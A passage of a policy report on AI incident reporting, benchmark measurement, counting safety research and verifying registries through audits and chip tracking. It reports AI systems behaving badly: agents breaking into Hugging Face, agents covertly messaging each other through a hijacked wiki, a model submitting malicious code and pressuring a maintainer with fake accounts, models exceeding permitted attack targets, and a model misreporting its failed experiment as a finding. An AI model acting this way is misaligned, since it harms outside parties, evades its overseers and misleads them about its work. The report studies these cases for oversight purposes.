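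Most of what the public knows came from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August after working with METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). But OpenAI limited the outside researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure, so their findings are useful evidence about the agents but very little evidence about the company's conduct.

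By 24 August, shortly before it published the technical report, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta used the state's ordinary legal powers to subpoena OpenAI in September (CBS News, 2026, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and to sue it on 16 November over a lack of adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). California could act without an incident report only because the breach was already public.

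In a separate case in the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and spent two months using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this before OpenAI had disclosed it, and the company confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI has since filed a report with the European Commission, which has declined to say when the report arrived. The Next Web observes that the code's deadlines depend on a breach or serious harm, so it is hard to tell when they begin for an AI system that behaves in unintended ways without doing measurable damage.

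### A government test that reached a real project

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes another case. During one of the institute's tests in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic explained in its own assessment that the institute had run the test with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards switched off.

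This was at least a hazard on the OECD's scale. It probably would not meet the EU's definition, because the model caused no serious harm, or California's, because the model deceived the maintainer rather than its developer. Unusually, the public body running the model knew more about the event than the company that built it. A reporting duty that applied only to developers would not cover such a body, though this one did publish its findings.

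The two cases are also hard to count consistently. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents, one victim and at least two models. A database could list it once, while a register of models would list it under each model involved. The British test was one event with one model, but the institute, Anthropic and the software project could each report it separately.

### GovAI's recommendations

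In September 2026, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, made seven recommendations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It argues that the public learned of that year's incidents from companies, victims, researchers and government testers, even though several places already had reporting laws. The table applies each recommendation to the two cases.

| Recommendation | Hugging Face breach | UK institute's test |
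|---|---|---|
| Include near misses | Little effect, since the agents did break in | Would make it reportable |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Would close the gap for the unreleased model | Would help only if the duty covered outside testers |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | Could have prevented OpenAI from limiting the questions | The institute investigated its own test |
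| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Could have shortened the five days between the two announcements | Could have told the maintainer who was behind the accounts |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Would help investigators examine the events of May and June | The institute had enough information to replay the scenario |
| Pilot a safe harbour for early, candid reports | OpenAI disclosed the breach and later faced a lawsuit | Less relevant to a public body |
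| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI described its repairs, but no reporting law made it share them with rivals | Both organisations published their analyses voluntarily |

The second recommendation would have made the most difference, because both events happened during tests. Arnold and Llerena expect the most capable models to keep appearing inside companies first, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. A near-miss rule would do little if it applied only to released models.

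Independent investigation matters nearly as much, but it would cost more. Somebody has to pay the investigators, give them access to confidential systems and decide which events are serious enough to investigate. The British case adds the complication that a government tester may need outside scrutiny too. An international body could provide investigators who are independent of both the developer and the government that ran the test.

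The safe harbour is the hardest to judge. Arnold and Llerena warn that, under voluntary reporting, companies that cooperate attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent, and KQED notes that other developers' silence does not prove they had no similar incidents. Legal protection might encourage them to report. Protection from penalties for late reporting would not have prevented California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was over its safeguards. Protection from every claim connected with a reported event would have prevented the lawsuit, but it would also let a company escape responsibility by reporting the event. A narrower rule could stop officials from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts in other ways. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which seems right while nobody knows how companies would respond.

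### Too many reports

A wider duty to report could leave officials with too many trivial reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns against mechanisms that are "too broad to be actionable". It argues that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them are separate tools, and that confusing them could lead to mechanisms that work badly. According to slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, and sharing information should not accidentally create a duty to report.

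The concern is reasonable for a system that accepts everything. The OECD's monitor finds about 30 incidents and hazards a day, by one of its estimates. If an official spent four hours on each, an authority would need 15 people working every day just to read them.

Developers could file even more reports. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). If one record in a thousand contained a minor breach of the rules, a duty to report every breach would have required 141 filings from one company's review.

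Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden. Only the most urgent events would require a rapid report, which could be a short notice followed later by the details. Developers could cover less serious events in periodic, combined reports, so that Anthropic's hypothetical 141 breaches would appear in one table. Arnold and Llerena also recommend minimum standards for testing. Without them, a company could avoid reports by looking for fewer problems.

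California's frontier law, SB 53, has so far covered too few incidents. By September 2026, the public knew of several cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local found that the law had covered none of them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. There is more evidence for widening its reporting duty than for keeping it narrow.

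### From a count to a rate

Even a complete count would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. According to Booth (2026), reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Wider use, more press coverage or more thorough searching could produce such a rise even if AI systems were becoming safer.

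The OECD tries to correct for press coverage by dividing incidents by all the AI events in the news. In a conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI events was stable. The monitor's page now shows that the share has fallen. The share is a useful check against reading too much into the rising total, but it still depends on what news outlets choose to cover. A week of product launches would lower it even if no failures were prevented, and a well-publicised lawsuit could raise it.

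Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of how much people use AI. For agents, this could be the number of hours they worked or tasks they attempted. The example below uses invented figures for two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that agents worked | 500 million | 1,000 million |
| Incidents that happened | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share that somebody reported | 10% | 25% |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 300 |
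| Reported incidents per million hours | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Actual incidents per million hours | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Suppose the number of AI incident reports triples while hours of use double. Reports per hour of use rise by half, but the actual incident rate has fallen by 40%, because people have become better at noticing and reporting incidents. A reliable trend therefore requires both a measure of use and an estimate of how many incidents go unreported.

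The right denominator also depends on the type of failure. Hours of use would suit the November event in the Larch example, but not the April one, which happened before anyone outside the company could use the model. For escapes during testing, the natural denominator is the number of test runs, so Anthropic's review could have produced a rough rate if its records were comparable with other companies'. A developer that reported five escapes in 100,000 tests might be more careful than one that reported a single escape in 1,000, because its rate would be a twentieth as high.

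Developers already know how many tests they run and how much customers use their hosted models. A registry could collect both figures every six months, when developers update their entries, and publish them as ranges if developers considered the exact numbers secret. For open-weight models, it could collect only the number of downloads, because nobody records how long the copies run.

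## Measuring capabilities and safety research

Governments would also want a registry or census to show what each model can do and how much work goes into making it safe. Both are harder to record than a model's size or release date, because test scores depend on the testing method and the amount of safety research depends on what counts as safety research.

### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Its tasks are small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The model scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% on the standard setup.

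The two setups use different harnesses, the software that passes each task to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* using the previous version of the model. The standard harness is the same for every company, and between requests the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

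| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Adapted harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The 17.5% and the 99.9% come from the same model, though an official who saw only those two figures would be unlikely to guess it. Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapted one. Recording cost is a poor substitute for recording effort, because the standard run with the most reasoning cost the least.

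OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that its own harness let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complete a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. ARC Prize now publishes both results. It regards the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and the adapted one as the way to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

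A registry needs both scores for the same reasons, but the higher one matters more for safety because it is closer to what a determined user could achieve. Developers can't be left to choose which one to report. OpenAI advertised the 99.9% score in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, as any company selling a product would. If a high score triggered registration or extra duties, OpenAI would have a reason to report the 62.7% instead.

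### How quickly a test wears out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that had defeated every model, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

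The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. But the errors can't explain the rise. At launch, all models together had solved only three Tier 4 problems, so they had solved at most three of the 31 that were left unchanged, or about 10%.

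Other changes are easier to miss. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens in November 2025 because they kept running out. Two months later, it found a fault in its automatic grading of one problem and raised the scores of the models that had answered it correctly. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, connection errors interrupted the model's work on 8 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI generally counted these as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved the eight interrupted problems, it would have scored 19%.

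Small tests also exaggerate small differences. Two of the 43 remaining Tier 4 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% therefore corresponds to 40 problems and the 90.2% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 37, a difference of three problems. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI had warned that an earlier record of 13% was ahead by only one problem, which was not statistically significant.

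Harder tests soon replace saturated ones. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collected 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and gave each model $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. A registry that recorded only "FrontierMath score" could list the same model at 97.6% or 3%, depending on the test. When a registry changes tests, it should run the old and new ones on the same models for a while, so that readers can relate the old scores to the new ones.

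### Equal on an index, unequal at work

An index that combines many benchmarks stays useful longer than a single benchmark, because its operators can add new tests as old ones become obsolete. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one example, but a single number hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. When Epoch AI calculated the index from software engineering tests alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

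In November 2026, the next versions of the two models were roughly level on the index (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). But when Epoch AI tested them on tasks from its own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

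*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the previous round, in which staff checked each piece of work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of those requirements, which may have been the easy ones. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece from that round. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models.

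These results come from a single employer, whose staff also did the grading, so another workplace might rank the models differently. The set of tasks also changes. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult but lowers later averages, so a model could improve without its score rising.

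Still, the 17-point gap is a good reason not to base a capability entry on one index. Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can grade, but much of Epoch AI's work requires judgement. A hospital choosing between two suppliers would learn more from results on tasks like its own.

### What a capability entry should contain

The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, then in five attempts it has a 99.97% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.2^5), but only a 33% chance of being right every time (0.8^5). The first figure is relevant to an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and the second to a hospital that needs the correct dose every time. Most tests measure something closer to the chance of succeeding at least once. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a test of consistency,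 with 544 everyday questions that a model should answer correctly every time, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

Extra software and computing can also raise a model's score. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888, or 52 times as much.

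It also matters who ran the test. When OpenAI announced o3-mini, it gave two FrontierMath scores, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own test produced 11%, according to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, and the commenter did not know how OpenAI had reached the higher figure. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has seen more than half of the private Tier 4 problems, but this does not seem to have inflated its results. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it had not. Epoch AI could make this comparison only because it had withheld some problems from OpenAI.

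Registry entries for safety tests should also state whether the model's safeguards were on. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI tested Sol without the safeguards it applies in its products, so the 48% doesn't measure how often the product would misbehave.

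The table shows what a registry could require, with an invented cybersecurity test of Larch.

| Field | Larch's entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test and version | Network attack test, version 2, 200 tasks | Readers compare scores from before and after a correction |
| Harness and tools | Standard harness; a code interpreter but no internet | The same model could score 62.7% or 99.9% |
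| Effort and budget | Maximum effort; up to $50 per task | A cheap run hides what a richer user could do |
| Attempts | Five per task: 61% solved at least once, 22% every time | Nobody can tell luck from reliability |
| Failed runs | Three tasks lost to connection errors, counted as wrong | A network fault looks like a lack of ability |
| Safeguards | Off | Readers mistake the model's behaviour for the product's |
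| Tester | Developer's own staff, who had seen none of the tasks | The company picks the flattering setup |
| Date and model version | 14 April; the version before release | The result describes a model that no longer exists |

A developer already has all this information when it finishes a test, so filling in the fields should take little time. Repeating the test with a second harness is more expensive. Producing GPT-6 Astra's two best ARC-AGI-3 scores cost about $45,000 in total, which is far less than the cost of training a frontier model but too much for many universities that might want to check the result.

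### Joint tests by government institutes

The closest thing to an international measurement comes from a group of government testing bodies. It was set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes by ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member.

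The network's first joint test took place in October and November 2024. American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and a set of general knowledge questions in many languages. They used two testing programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the teams met every week and wrote down every choice that might affect a score, such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers and how long an answer could be. With these notes, they could trace a difference between two teams' results to a difference in method.

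Llama suited the exercise because its weights are public, so every team could run the same copy. With a closed model, outside testers can be less sure they are all testing the same version, because the developer can update it between tests. Many of China's leading models are also open-weight, so the network could test them without China joining.

The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The network presented the work in Paris in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. A language model and human reviewers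 both graded the answers.

The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the language model as a grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. A tester who relied on automatic grading might therefore mistake the grader's poor grasp of Telugu for a failure in the model being tested, or miss a real failure. Translation also caused problems, because a prompt that is dangerous in one country may make little sense in another when translated word for word. The table of fields above should therefore include a row for language in any test of a model used worldwide.

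The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The participants concentrated on how to test agents rather than on which model did best. This was sensible because agents take many steps and use outside tools, which gives two teams many more ways to get different results.

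The network has since turned to helping others run tests. In July 2026, it published guidance for independent evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), and met companies and civil society groups in Seoul, according to UK AISI (2026). It does not test every new frontier model. Its three exercises covered only a handful of models, too few to fill a registry, and no developer has to take part. But the network has shown that institutes in different countries can run the same test on the same model and explain differences in their results, which they would need to do for any international record of capabilities.

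### Four ways to count safety research

Safety research has no unit as obvious as a test score. A census could count papers, researchers, money or computing power.

Papers are the easiest to count because they are public. In a 2024 estimate based on an automatic classification of AI papers, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, counted about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. The number per year about quadrupled over that period.

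The best-known recent estimate of the number of AI safety researchers is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety, estimated the full-time staff of each and added them up. The total was about 1,100 people, of whom 600 did technical research and 500 worked on subjects such as policy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 other staff. This kind of count easily misses a professor who spends two days a week on safety in an ordinary computer science department, and it depends heavily on guesses about teams inside large companies.

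The two estimates can't cover the same field. The Observatory's figure is equivalent to about 5,000 papers a year. If the 300 technical researchers of 2022 had written all of them, each would have averaged 17 a year, or more if papers had several authors. The Observatory probably defines safety much more broadly. A broad definition can include a paper on making image recognition more reliable in fog, even if its author never thought of it as AI safety, while a narrow one may include only work on preventing advanced AI from escaping human control. Either definition is reasonable, but a government that divided its safety budget by a count based on the wrong one would get a meaningless figure.

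Money is harder to add up because the same grant can appear in several accounts. The British government's Alignment Project, for example, began in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its partners included Canada's safety institute, charities, Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic. If every partner and every university that received a grant reported its share as safety spending, adding up the reports would count some of the money twice. A census should count money only where researchers spend it, and should record the year they spend it, since funders often announce several years' money at once.

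Computing power is the least visible of the four. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to that share. Outsiders could not check either the promise or the report. But a developer could easily measure this share, because it already has to track which projects use its chips.

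### How a small error doubles the count

A census of papers would need software to sort them, because nobody can read a million papers a year. Even good software can badly miscount papers on a rare topic. Suppose 20,000 of 1,000,000 AI papers (2%) concern safety, and a classifier finds 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would count 37,600 safety papers, nearly twice the true number, because it would flag 18,000 papers correctly and 19,600 wrongly.

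| | Flagged as safety | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Other papers | 19,600 | 960,400 | 980,000 |
| Total | 37,600 | 962,400 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier returns 37,600 papers instead of 20,000, and more than half of them are not about safety. Papers on other subjects outnumber safety papers 49 to 1, so the classifier has many more chances to include one by mistake.

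The error also distorts trends. If the true number of safety papers doubled to 40,000 while the total number of papers stayed the same, the classifier would flag 55,200 (36,000 correctly and 19,200 wrongly). The published count would rise by only 47%.

Statisticians can correct the total if they know how often the classifier errs:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

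In the example, this gives (0.0376 − 0.02) ÷ (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.02, the correct 2%. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the statisticians believed it was 1.5% instead of 2%, they would estimate about 25,500 papers, 28% too many.

Experts have to read a random sample of papers to estimate the error rates. False alarms are easy to find among the flagged papers. Missed papers are much rarer, at about one in 480 unflagged papers, so a reader who checked 1,000 unflagged papers would expect to find only two. Any published count should therefore be a range and come with its definition and the size of the sample checked.

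### Company research and work with two purposes

Companies do a large part of their safety work without publishing a paper. For example, OpenAI described its new test for models that exceed their permitted target in a few sentences of a product announcement. Companies keep some work internal because it would help competitors, and some findings secret for security reasons. A paper count therefore understates the contribution of the firms that know most about frontier models, and could make a company look less careful just because it has become more secretive.

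A registry could get around this by asking developers about the inputs to their safety research, which don't reveal what the staff have discovered. When developers update their entries twice a year, each could report how many full-time staff work on safety and what share of its computing power they use.

A harder problem is work that makes a model both safer and more useful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to help with crimes and makes it a better assistant. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model" and lists a better understanding of what users want as one reason. Customers would pay for that improvement even if they had no interest in safety.

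Suppose Larch's developer employs 300 researchers. Fifteen work only on safety, for instance by trying to make Larch misbehave, and another 45 do work that serves both safety and capabilities. The company could honestly report that either 5% or 20% of its researchers work on safety. If governments praised a high share, companies would choose the higher figure. The form should have separate entries for the two groups, with examples of what belongs in each. Published totals could then include both the narrow and the broad count, so readers could use whichever they need.

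### What a government could learn

An annual count that kept the same definition would show whether safety research was keeping up with AI development. By McAleese's estimates, the number of technical safety researchers doubled in three years. At the fourfold yearly growth that Kumar and Manning assume, the computing power used for AI would grow 64-fold in three years. This doesn't show that the field is 32 times too small, because nobody knows how many researchers a given amount of computing power requires.

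A breakdown of safety research by topic, employer and funder may be more useful than a total. A government could see that nobody in the country studies how models behave in one of its languages, that a field depends on one donor, or that most of its safety researchers work for two companies and would be hard to consult if those companies were under investigation. The UN's Scientific Panel, whose mandate is to assess existing research, could publish such a breakdown without asking states for secret information.

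A government could not determine whether a particular model is safe by counting researchers or papers. Larch's developer could have doubled its safety staff in March, and the model could still have failed its test in April. Counting papers also gives a hundred weak ones more weight than one method that works. If a government rewarded safety teams for their size, companies would probably enlarge them on paper first, since the 45 researchers in the Larch example could easily be moved from one column to the other. To find out whether the research improves safety, officials would have to ask developers which safety methods they put into use and compare later test results and incident rates, keeping the test conditions the same.

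## Checking whether the record is true and complete

A developer can file a false entry or not file one. The figures and test results in Larch's entry can be compared with other evidence, but an undeclared model has no entry to check, so anyone looking for one has to rely on information from chip sellers, cloud companies or the developer's own employees, or on data about electricity use.

### Comparing an entry with the developer's files

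The cheapest check is an audit of documents. For example, an auditor could check Larch's declared training compute of 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP against the hardware records. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is realistic for a data-centre chip of the early 2020s, the run took 100 million chip-hours. That is about 35,000 chips running continuously from January to April. If the developer's invoice showed only 60 million chip-hours, the auditor would need an explanation. The developer might have exaggerated the compute, used faster chips or rented more of them elsewhere.

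This kind of audit shows whether the developer's files agree with the entry and with each other, but not whether the auditor has received all of them. The EU's AI Office can demand a provider's technical documentation, but an auditor without legal powers needs the developer's consent.

In November 2026 OpenAI invited Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work on its premises, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They can read selected tests, many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. They can ask for more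 access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves each member of the team. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

Apollo Research has a longer pilot, with six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will look for, including whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them.

OpenAI's pilot with Transluce does not involve a registry, but a registry's auditors would need much the same access. The most useful term for them to copy is Transluce's promise to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so that readers can judge how much it might have missed. The pilot's weakness is that OpenAI chooses the evaluators, what they can examine and for how long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes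 the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but finds that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Repeating the developer's tests

Outsiders can also rerun a test and compare the scores, and for a released model they often need only an ordinary customer account. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They concluded that those abilities were becoming harder to measure, so even experienced testers may struggle to confirm a developer's figures.

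Testers can't check some fields without the developer's help. Only the developer can switch off Larch's safeguards, or provide the version that got around its network limits in April. Testers also have to know that they've been given the right version. To make this possible, the developer could file a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights, when it registers the model. Changing even one weight would change the code, so anyone with access to the weights could later confirm that they had the registered model.

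Repeating a test is a good way to check a claimed score, but a poor way to check a claim that a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as accepting that evaluations cannot yet certify a model as safe. Small changes to a prompt's wording can alter the result, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might prove dangerous.

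Scholefield and colleagues also discuss the researcher Righetti's argument that a low score on a test for a dangerous ability is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, while a model that answers them well might still be of little use to an amateur. This argument holds only if the tester got the model to perform as well as it can. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% and 99.9% on the same puzzles in different setups, so a low score from a single setup can be misleading.

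Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of government institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance. The network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. For now, companies decide whether most outside testers see anything beyond the public product.

### Computing records and visits to data centres

If a developer rents chips, the cloud company has its own record of how many the developer used and when. Belfield proposes giving auditors of the largest data centres ongoing, anonymised usage reports. In one version, the auditor sends a mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the customer's work stays secret.

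That restriction also limits what the auditor can conclude, because a chip could be just as busy running a model for customers as training one. Some developers, including Google, own their data centres, so the usage records come from the same company that made the declaration and are no more independent than its other files.

Inspectors who visited a data centre could count the chips, read their serial numbers and look for tampering. Belfield wants their findings checked against the usage reports. A visit in December would show that a company had enough chips to train Larch, but not how those chips were used in March, so inspectors would also need the usage records. Belfield proposes both inspections and usage reports as future steps, and neither the EU nor California routinely inspects data centres to confirm what developers declare about training.

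### Following the chips

Tracking chips offers the best chance of finding a large undeclared training run, because a developer needs many chips and few companies make them. Belfield's plan for an international agreement on advanced AI chips has four phases.

| Phase | What governments would do | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Give every advanced chip a unique identifier and have makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer | A list of who owns large numbers of chips |
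| Chain of custody | Hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, and audit random samples | A reason for each owner to report sales honestly |
| Features on the chip | Require chips that can confirm their location, or that slow down or stop without a regularly renewed permission | Evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's paperwork |
| Link to an international AI agency | Refuse advanced chips to states that don't take part in the agency's oversight | A reason for states to join |

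The registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It would track chips from the factory to their destruction, so officials could see who had gathered enough of them to train a frontier model. They could then ask why a company with 35,000 advanced chips had no model in the AI registry. The company might have a good reason, such as only running other people's models.

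Belfield expects random audits to be enough, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose the chip registry lists a million chips, and 35,000 of them, enough to train Larch, are no longer where their owners say. An inspector who checked 100 chips at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.965^100). This works only if the inspector chooses the chips freely and the owners have no time to bring in substitutes. The sample would still leave out chips that nobody registered, including any that a company bought before the registry opened.

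Location checks could replace some of the travel. A trusted computer sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so moving a chip 5,000 kilometres farther away would delay its reply by about 50 milliseconds. (Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, which is far too small.) A late reply proves little, because a congested network can also cause a delay. But no signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied its secret key into another device.

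### American law on chip tracking

The United States is close to requiring some of this for exports. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allowed inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

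The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The House's version now includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The article cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March had weaknesses. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that on-site audits were only one of about four options, and that the Department of Commerce would choose among them. The bill called the audits "periodic", but Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can move the evidence before the inspectors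 arrive. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

A larger limitation for a world registry is that the March text covered only chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them. Most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States, where this rule would not apply. The rule could help to show that a foreign data centre holds the chips its owner bought, but it wouldn't cover how those chips are used, and it wouldn't reveal a secret training run in the United States.

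### Cloud customers, electricity and satellite pictures

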